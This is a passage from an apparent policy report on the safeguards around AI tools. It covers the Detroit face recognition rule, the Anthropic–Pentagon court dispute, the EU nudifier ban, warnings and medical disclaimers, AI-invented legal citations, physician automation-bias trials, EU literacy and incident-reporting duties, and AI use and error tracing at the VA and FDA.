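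Sixteen is a small number compared with the thousands of departments that may use face recognition, and police credit the technology with solving difficult cases. But sixteen is a minimum, because officers rarely disclose that they used it. When the Post published its findings, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring them to. Williams was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU did not take up her case publicly until 2026.

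Detroit has the best-known stricter rule on police use of face recognition. In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, by agreeing to pay $300,000 and change its policy. Officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law. Detroit's rule is better than "a match is only a lead" because it identifies the false corroboration detectives had relied on, the photo line-up, and because it applies when a second person, the judge, sees the request. It still fails if the officer doesn't tell the judge about the software, as the ACLU says happened in Kimberlee Williams' case.

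It is harder to tell whether the rule has changed practice. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none after the settlement. But at a rate of three arrests in about five years, the city would have roughly a one-in-three chance of going nearly two years without another even if nothing had changed. A better measure would be the number of warrant requests that supervisors or judges turned down for lack of other evidence.

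Courts may now provide stronger enforcement. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, already had a policy that face recognition matches were only leads. The Post had found four arrests there without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor had said that he trusted officers to use common sense. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. Osorio still has to prove his case, but a detective who may have to pay damages has a new reason to obey the rule.

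### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Nobody doubted that Tesla or the police could set stricter limits. But in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after disagreeing about whether a provider should be able to limit how a government uses its tool.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its AI model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. This account comes mainly from the appeals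 court's opinion, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and from Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove people from decisions about targets, according to Fortune (2026). It objected to depending on a supplier that might withdraw the tool. A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's power to change Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad had made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument on its side, since the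 armed forces answer to elected leaders and to the law, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive.

In response, Anthropic told the court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". It also said that the contract language it received as a compromise would have let the Pentagon disregard the two safeguards at will. That seems right, because a statement of present intentions doesn't bind anyone, and a later secretary could change them. A provider may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, which matters a great deal if the model is to choose targets. But as Fortune noted, the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance", and a vague limit gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it.

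Courts have reached different results under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic of the government. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Having no kill switch didn't help Anthropic, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't use an old one for ever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing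 a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as covering subversive and deceptive acts, and saw no sign that Congress meant it to apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, contains a similar complaint about the uncertainty for other suppliers.

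Neither court held that a provider may never restrict a government's use of its tool. But under the majority's reading, the more reliably a provider can enforce a limit, the more easily the Pentagon can call the provider a risk. A clause that nobody could enforce would concern the Pentagon less, though safety engineers would prefer a limit that the provider can enforce.

The Pentagon could have bought another company's model without designating Anthropic, as customers normally do when they dislike a supplier's terms. The majority accepted the Pentagon's reason for going further, that examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s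 Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

### The EU ban on intimate images

Legislators can avoid such disputes by setting the limit themselves. The EU did this with its ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, which has been in force since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's 2025 proposal didn't include the ban. EU governments and the European Parliament added it during negotiations in 2026, with the governments focusing on "nudifier" apps, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

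The ban is stricter for providers than for deployers. A provider can break it unintentionally if its system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks adequate technical safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the specific purpose of making such material. An advertising agency is therefore not liable merely because the image generator it uses could produce a fake nude, but the generator's maker might be.

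The word "reproducible" presumably protects a provider whose system produces a one-off image that nobody can obtain again. Consent is a harder problem because it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a filter that recognises a naked body can't detect whether the person agreed. A provider with no way to check may have to block all realistic sexual images of identifiable people, including those of adults who did consent. The ban is only days old, so nobody knows yet how strictly regulators will interpret "adequate". But a provider that relies only on its terms of service, which are not a technical measure, would be taking a considerable risk.

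### When forbidding a misuse is not enough

Providers often act as if forbidding a misuse is enough, even when they could foresee and block it. One argument for this view is that an adult who misuses a tool after being told not to is responsible for doing so. On this view, requiring the provider to prevent the misuse as well gives users less reason to be careful and subjects everyone else to restrictions designed for the worst users.

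Restrictions can also block legitimate requests. Suppose an image generator receives 100,000 requests a day, and 100 of them are attempts to make sexual images of real people (invented figures). A filter that stops 95% of these attempts and wrongly refuses 1% of other requests would block 95 abusive requests and 999 innocent ones, or more than ten wrong refusals for every abuse it prevents. This is clearly worth it for fake nudes, because an innocent user loses a few minutes while a victim may suffer for years. The same rate of wrong refusals would be much harder to justify if the misuse were students getting help with their homework.

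An enforced limit that stops careless people is worth having even if a few determined people defeat it, because much foreseeable misuse is careless. McGee, for example, only dropped his phone, whereas putting an orange in a steering wheel takes planning. The second defence of written limits, that determined people get round enforced ones, is therefore not a good reason to rely on written limits alone.

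The argument from responsibility also does not account for the people who get hurt. Benavides Leon was standing beside a parked car and had never accepted Tesla's terms, and neither the cleaner nor the woman in a fake nude has a contract with the provider. Blaming the user afterwards may be fair, but it doesn't protect these people. A provider that foresees a misuse already expects some users to break the rule, so it can't reasonably rely on the rule alone.

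Forbidding a misuse is not enough when the provider can block it without losing much legitimate use and the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. It may be enough when the provider can't tell misuse from proper use, or when a block would do more harm than it prevents. For instance, the vendor of a face recognition program can't see whether a detective has checked an alibi, so the police department and the courts have to enforce the rule that detectives check alibis. But the vendor can make the software reject a picture of half a face. At the benefits agency, the provider could keep the fraud list away from ordinary caseworkers by changing one account setting, which would be much better than relying on a clause in the contract.

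## Instructions, warnings and training for users

An account setting can keep the fraud list away from ordinary caseworkers, but a fraud officer has to learn from instructions or training what a score of 91 means. Safety engineers rank such information last among protections, because users often don't act on it.

### What good instructions contain

Article 13 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its intended purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect that accuracy. The instructions must also cover foreseeable misuse. INNOQ, a software consultancy that publishes the Act online, also lists human oversight measures, the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs.

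A manual can mention all of these and still be useless. The table uses invented figures to show two ways to fill in five of the entries for the fraud program.

| Entry | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Supports fraud prevention" | "Ranks open claims for checks by trained fraud officers. Do not use it to refuse a claim." |
| Accuracy | "Highly accurate" | "In testing, 30 of every 100 claims that scored above 90 were fraudulent." |
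| Known failure conditions | "Results may vary" | "Wrongly flags claimants with several employers twice as often as others." |
| Oversight measures | "Requires human review" | "A senior officer checks the payslips before payments stop. Allow 20 minutes per file." |
| Maintenance | "Regular updates" | "The provider retests accuracy every six months and whenever the benefit rules change." |

The accuracy entry alone could change how an officer reads the cleaner's file. If 70 of every 100 people with high scores have done nothing wrong, an innocent explanation is more likely than fraud.

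*Article 13* also requires the information to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but conciseness and completeness can conflict. A complete manual for the fraud program might run to eighty pages, and an officer with a long queue won't open it. But the Act directs the instructions to deployers, so the agency could keep the full manual for whoever monitors the program and give its officers a single page.

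That page might well contain the line "Verify all outputs", which an officer can't follow because it doesn't explain what verifying involves. A clerk could follow this version:

> For each of the last three months, add up the claimant's payslips from every employer and compare the total with the income on the claim form. If all three totals match to within 5%, close the flag. If a total doesn't match or a payslip is missing, check the tax office's wage record. If you still can't explain the difference after 20 minutes, stop and pass the file to the senior officer. Leave the payments running.

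With a specific instruction, the clerk knows what to check, against which source and when to stop, and the agency can work out whether the instruction is realistic. If each check takes eight minutes on average, checking a daily quota of sixty files takes eight hours, so the agency must either cut the quota or accept that people will skip checks. A general instruction such as "Verify all outputs" makes that choice easy to miss, and the clerk gets blamed for any error that gets through.

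The specific version mainly helps users catch the error its author knew about. A clerk who follows it exactly could miss a file in which the program has confused two claimants with the same name. The agency would need to add checks as it learns of new errors, and remove old checks so that the page doesn't become as long as a manual again.

### Where warnings fail

A warning prevents harm only if the user notices it, reads it, understands it, believes it and is able to comply. Even if nine in ten of the users who reach each step pass it, only 59% get through all five (0.9⁵).

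Improving the weakest step usually raises compliance most. Suppose 95% of officers pass each of the first four steps, but only 30% of those who remain have time to do what the warning asks (invented figures). About 24% of officers would comply. A warning that nobody could fail to notice would raise compliance to 26%, while giving officers more time, so that 60% of those who remain could act, would raise it to 49%. Managers may still prefer to redesign the warning because that costs less than adding staff.

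Repetition mainly affects the first two steps. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, after they had seen dozens of harmless prompts. Users also have little reason to reread a warning that is identical on every output, because it contains nothing about the particular output.

A fluent answer can make a warning harder to believe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that confident language increases over-reliance, but found no study that had tested this directly. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about common health problems. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, so hedged wording may not work as a warning. When judging wrong advice, they agreed that it was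 accurate 23% of the time, and 36% of the time for advice about a headache with visual disturbance. However, the researchers decided which advice was wrong without asking a clinician to confirm it.

Workload affects the last step most obviously, but complying can also cost money. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey suggesting that people without regular access to primary care are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Many of the people told to "see a doctor" will therefore find that hard to do.

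### Medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports how AI models released between 2022 and 2025 answered 500 common medical questions. The share of answers stating outright that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share kept falling after 2023.

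They also reported that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their detailed results. One of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included a disclaimer in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which would put the average for the four at about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out advice to see a doctor from their count. Reis and colleagues included it and found it in 97% of 908 answers to real patients' questions. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, measured both kinds of message in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Two smaller studies, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* and *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked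 at back pain and children's hip X-rays.

| Source | Subject | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | General medical questions, 2025 models | Statement that the model isn't qualified | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Undiagnosed symptoms | Advice to see a professional | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health | Statement that the model isn't qualified | 11% |
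| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health | Advice to see a professional | 85% |
| *Discordance* | Back pain | Health disclaimer | 82.8% for text, 28% for images |
| *Potential and Pitfalls* | Hip X-rays | Statement that the model can't give formal advice or a diagnosis | 60% to 97%, depending on the model |

Many chatbots now rarely state that they aren't doctors, but most answers still advise the user to see one. The two studies used different questions, so the rise from 0.97% to 11% is not evidence that disclaimers are coming back. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found them in no more than 24% of the same model's answers to any group of users. The 11% is also an average across models that differed widely. Of the 41 that Flathers and colleagues tested, 21 included the statement in fewer than 2%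 of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%.

The loss of "I'm not a doctor" may not matter much, since the sentence doesn't tell anyone what to do. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, although the researchers did not vary disclaimers independently of accuracy and tone. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer seems more valuable than including it in every answer. About a third of the questions in the study by Reis and colleagues concerned complaints for which online advice was enough at first, yet most of the answers to them still included advice to see a professional. More urgent wording for more urgent cases could help a patient tell a rash from an emergency, and all four models did use it.

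### Invented legal citations

Lawyers have had clearer warnings than almost any other group of AI users. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers.

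Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The database grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only recently found.

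The count can't show how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. It could rise because more people use AI, because judges and opponents check more carefully, or because Charlotin's search improves. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and includes some cases in which a court never confirmed that anyone had used AI. Many of the people in it are not lawyers. Three of five early cases from April to June 2023 involved people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata*. The count also leaves out lawyers who read about the fines and started checking their citations, so sanctions may have deterred some people even as the total grew.

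Individual cases are better evidence of where the warnings fail. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained staff. After learning that his filing contained invented quotations, he removed the quotation marks, but his description of the cases was still wrong. He had presumably read and understood every warning his firm gave, but he didn't open the decisions and check his argument against them, which takes much longer than removing quotation marks. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

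Courts are making the instruction more specific. Florida now requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This is better than a general warning about AI because it names two checks, the second of which would have covered the subcommittee chairman's mistake. Switching to specialist software is not enough, since a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by the library, found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time. A rule about citations also doesn't cover other kinds of invention, such as the false police testimony described in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

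### Trials of warnings and training

The physicians in Pakistan who scored worse after seeing flawed chatbot advice had all completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For half of the physicians, ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The advice was optional, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

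Errors in the AI's advice on three of six cases lowered physicians' average score by 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, even though the physicians had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with correct advice, the drop in the other three was about 28 points. The physicians might have done worse without the course, but errors in AI advice remained a serious problem for them.

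A later trial added a warning to the training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a red, amber or green signal for each case. The signal came from the average judgement of three other language models. The group that saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

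This is encouraging because the signal changed from case to case, so physicians could use it to decide where to spend their effort, which a fixed disclaimer doesn't allow. But Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the signal together, so either could have produced the gain. Half of the cases contained an error, far more than a physician would normally see, and a red light that rarely appears might have a different effect. The light could also turn green on a wrong answer if the three other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

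The benefit of training is harder to establish. In a trial described by LUMS, a university in Lahore, 58 physicians took a 20-hour course. Those who then used GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional online resources. Because both groups took the course, the trial measured the benefit of GPT-4o, not of the training. LUMS concludes that training is essential for safe use, which may be true, but a trial of the course would need a group that used GPT-4o without taking it.

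There is better evidence that knowing the job helps. In the LUMS trial, physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which involved red flags and context that it seems to have missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. An agency with a small training budget might therefore do more good by teaching its fraud officers about irregular wages than about how language models work.

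### The EU's staff-literacy duty

The AI Act sets a general training duty that isn't tied to a particular job or tool. Under the original Article 4, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, providers and deployers had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The softer wording, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, requires only measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. The full text is in *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

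The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. For example, a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus has little need for a training programme. The old duty already required only effort, through the words "to their best extent", which limits the change. Employers must still consider their staff's experience, the context, and the people they use the system on.

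But the word "sufficient" at least gave people grounds to ask whether staff knew enough. An employer can now meet the duty with a course that teaches staff very little. The Bundesnetzagentur requires no certificate, fixed format or AI officer, though it recommends keeping records. It also warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. For high-risk systems, the separate requirement that reviewers have the necessary competence and training will matter more once it applies.

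### Whose fault it is when users ignore instructions

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course, and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks is "no longer an excuse". This is largely fair for lawyers, because they have a licence and a duty to the court, can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, and are often the last to see a filing before the other side does. If software companies paid the fines, lawyers would have less reason to check.

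Responsibility can also fall on the employer. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because accepting faulty AI as an excuse would "absolve employers whenever they make a mistake". On this view, the benefits agency is responsible for its officer's failure to read the payslips, just as it would be without the program.

A failure the provider can predict is part of the tool's design, whoever is to blame for it. In a hypothetical example, a legal research tool invents 2% of its citations and lawyers check 70% of the citations they file, so six in every 1,000 are both false and unchecked. If the provider makes the tool match citations against a court database, and this removes 90% of the invented ones, the figure falls to 0.6 in 1,000 even if lawyers check no more than before. To achieve the same result through warnings and fines,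 courts would have to get lawyers to check 97% of their citations. Lawyers might check less once the tool improved, but even if they checked only 40%, the figure would be 1.2 in 1,000.

Article 13 partly supports this reply, because a provider that has listed a foreseeable misuse in its manual can't easily claim later that it didn't expect it. Tesla's manual described the roads Autosteer was meant for, but the company still had to recall two million cars.

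Fining a lawyer for filing invented citations doesn't rule out fixing the tool, and the fine does the least to help people who had no part in the mistake. AFP quotes a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who said that invented citations waste the opposing party's money and can damage the reputation of judges falsely named as their authors. User responsibility is also a much weaker safeguard when users have no training, like people who represent themselves, or no time, like an officer with sixty files to clear.

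The benefits agency could reduce the burden on its officers by building the payslip instruction into the software. The program would not open an investigation until the officer had entered the number of employers and three monthly totals. Some officers would enter any figures the form accepted, but the agency could identify those who had stopped checking by comparing their figures with the payslips.

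## Feedback, complaints, appeals and incident reports

Even if every officer enters the payslip totals honestly, the fraud program will still flag some people wrongly, and the agency will often find out about a mistake only when somebody speaks up. The cleaner might phone to say that her money has stopped and she has done nothing wrong. The agency's response depends largely on how the call handler logs the call, because an organisation can treat the same words as product feedback, a complaint, an appeal or an incident report.

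| Channel | Who speaks | Who must answer | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feedback | Usually a user, such as the fraud officer | Often nobody, though the provider may read it | A later version of the tool |
| Complaint | Anyone with a grievance | The organisation at fault, or its regulator | How the organisation behaves, sometimes with an apology or compensation |
| Appeal | The affected person or a representative | Someone with the power to decide the case again | The decision itself |
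| Incident report | The provider, the deployer or a member of staff | A safety body inside or outside the organisation | The tool everywhere, through a repair, a warning or a recall |

When a cleaner calls to dispute a decision that stopped her payments, what happens next depends on how the handler logs the call. If it is logged as feedback, nobody has to reopen her file. A complaint may get her an apology while her payments stay stopped. An appeal can restore her money but may leave the program unchanged, so the next shift worker has the same problem. An incident report could get the program fixed for everyone, but the body that receives it usually has no power over her claim. Since she is unlikely to know these differences, the safest rule is for staff to open an appeal whenever a caller disputes a decision, and to pass the facts to whoever maintains the program.

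### Articles 72, 73 and 86

US federal agencies are required to offer feedback and appeals only where they consider them appropriate. The AI Act sets more specific duties for high-risk systems, but these will have little effect until the definition of "high-risk" starts to apply in December 2027.

*Article 72*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data may come from deployers, but police and other law enforcement bodies don't have to share sensitive operational data. The provider of a face recognition program might therefore never learn that a match led to a wrongful arrest. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves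 providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it.

The AI Act's *Article 73* covers serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report to the regulator in the country where the incident happened as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or probably did. The latest it can report, counting from when it learns of the incident, is:

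- two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for anything else.

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

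Under Article 73, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, some providers, including those that build a system on their own general-purpose model, report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national regulator. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September, but the final version was still not out by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

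The cleaner's missing rent money probably wouldn't count as a serious incident unless the program had also broken a law such as a ban on discrimination. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* describes her own right to an explanation. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues, as the EDPS does, that people need an explanation before they can challenge a decision.

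Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to change the decision. To get her money back, the cleaner would have to appeal under benefits or data-protection law. She could also complain to the regulator under Article 85 if she thought someone had broken the Act. Her complaint might lead to an investigation but wouldn't reopen her claim.

### From a noticed error to a repair

A working channel has six steps, and at the benefits agency they might go like this:

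1. **Detect.** The cleaner or an officer notices that the agency has stopped payments by mistake.
2. **Attribute.** Someone checks the records and finds that the investigation began with a score of 91.
3. **Report.** The officer sends the facts to a named team.
4. **Triage.** The team sorts reports by harm and urgency and looks for repeats. Stopped rent money needs action that day, and ten reports about shift workers are probably one problem.
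5. **Fix.** The agency restores the payments, and the provider corrects the program. The agency also searches for other claimants with several employers, because most of them won't have called.
6. **Tell the reporter.** The cleaner and the officer both hear what changed.

Most errors are lost in the first three steps. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 harmful errors, people might notice 40% of them (400), trace 30% of those to the tool (120) and report 20% of those (24). A manager who took the 24 reports for the total would underestimate the problem by a factor of about 40.

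Of the 976 unreported errors, 600 went unnoticed, 280 were noticed but never traced to the tool, and 96 were traced to the tool but not reported. A simpler form can help only with those 96. If the agency could trace every error that people noticed, it would receive 80 reports, even if people were no more willing to file them.

The number of reports is also a poor way to compare tools. A program that made only 100 harmful errors would produce the same 24 reports if people noticed 60% of them, traced 80% of those and reported half of the errors they traced. A rise in reports after an agency improves its channel may therefore be good news. Reports also underrepresent missed fraud, because the cleaner has good reason to complain about a false alarm but a fraudster whom the program overlooked has no reason to report the error.

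### The Veterans Affairs chat tools

Tracing incidents to AI failed almost completely at the VA, which runs hospitals for US veterans. The VA and the Defense Department share a patient-safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors and near misses. The VA Office of Inspector General searched the system for any mention of AI and found none (*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, June 2026).

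VA staff were using AI. The department offered them two general-purpose chat tools that they could use with patient information, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT. A clinician could paste in a patient's details, ask for a note and copy the answer into the medical record. The VA had no way to measure how many did so, but staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries.

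Errors in such notes can affect care. The inspector general cites a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues in which AI-written clinical documentation had a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.5%. The researchers rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

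The VA had classed a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, so the seven federal practices applied to it. The scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the note. The chat tools could draft much the same note from a transcript, but the VA hadn't classed them as high-impact. By April 2026, the department had completed every safeguard field in its inventory for its deployed high-impact uses, which didn't include the chat tools.

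VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspector general called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds links to existing pages while a chat tool writes something new. A doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page, but can't tell from a drafted note alone whether the patient has no allergies or the tool left one out.

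The leaders had a better argument in the White House memo, which directs agencies to cut unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". But the memo also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. As with the Energy Department's Copilot tools, whether the high-impact label applies depends on the use. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through their own interview transcripts, checked the output against the originals, and reasonably concluded that this use was not high-impact. That conclusion does not extend to drafting a patient's medical record with the same software.

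The VA Office of Inspector General's January memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. An informal partnership between the department's chief AI officer and an AI institute with three staff led the generative AI work, and neither coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the chat tools. The centre's AI lead could recall only one meeting about AI with the office that oversees the institute.

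In 2025 the centre asked the Defense Health Agency, its partner in the reporting system, to add AI to the drop-down list of causes, but no formal decision followed. Without that option, a safety manager might file a case under what happened to the patient and never mention the chat tool. Medical records also didn't mark which notes were AI-written, so investigators could not look back for a pattern.

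The empty search result doesn't show whether the chat tools were safe or had hurt anyone. The inspector general identified a risk but described no injured patient, and such a patient would have been very hard to find with the records the VA kept.

After the January memo, the VA gave the patient-safety centre a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee. The centre also planned to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system, agree a standard definition of an AI safety error, and teach staff to recognise and report them. In June the inspector general recommended that the VA define which clinical uses of the chat tools it permits, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to them, and include AI in its existing safety programmes. The VA agreed to the last two and accepted the first "in principle", with a target of April 2027 for all three. The inspector general's office lists all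 three recommendations as open.

A new category in the drop-down list will help only when the person filing the report knows that AI wrote the note. The VA promises "transparency mechanisms" in its plan but doesn't commit to marking AI-written notes. Marking them would probably help more with tracing than any measure the plan lists.

### Incident reports for medical devices

Makers of medical devices have had a dedicated reporting route for decades. In the US, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians and patients, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains.

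In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices to the FDA's database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device. Two product types, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four most-reported product types account for about 82%. Either way, most of the devices had few reports or none. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two most-reported products are bad, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

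Many reports were too incomplete to investigate. Every one lacked the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Location matters a great deal for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients. Both reports filed as deaths came with a statement that the death was unrelated to the device.

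The form is part of the problem because its three event types (malfunction, injury and death) suit a broken pump better than a program that has become less accurate for one group of patients. Such a program may run exactly as its maker built it, and a doctor cannot recognise the trend from one wrong result.

Recalls suggest that the databases miss many device faults. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, they found no report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. But manufacturers may have discovered some of those faults themselves, and a search by device name can miss reports.

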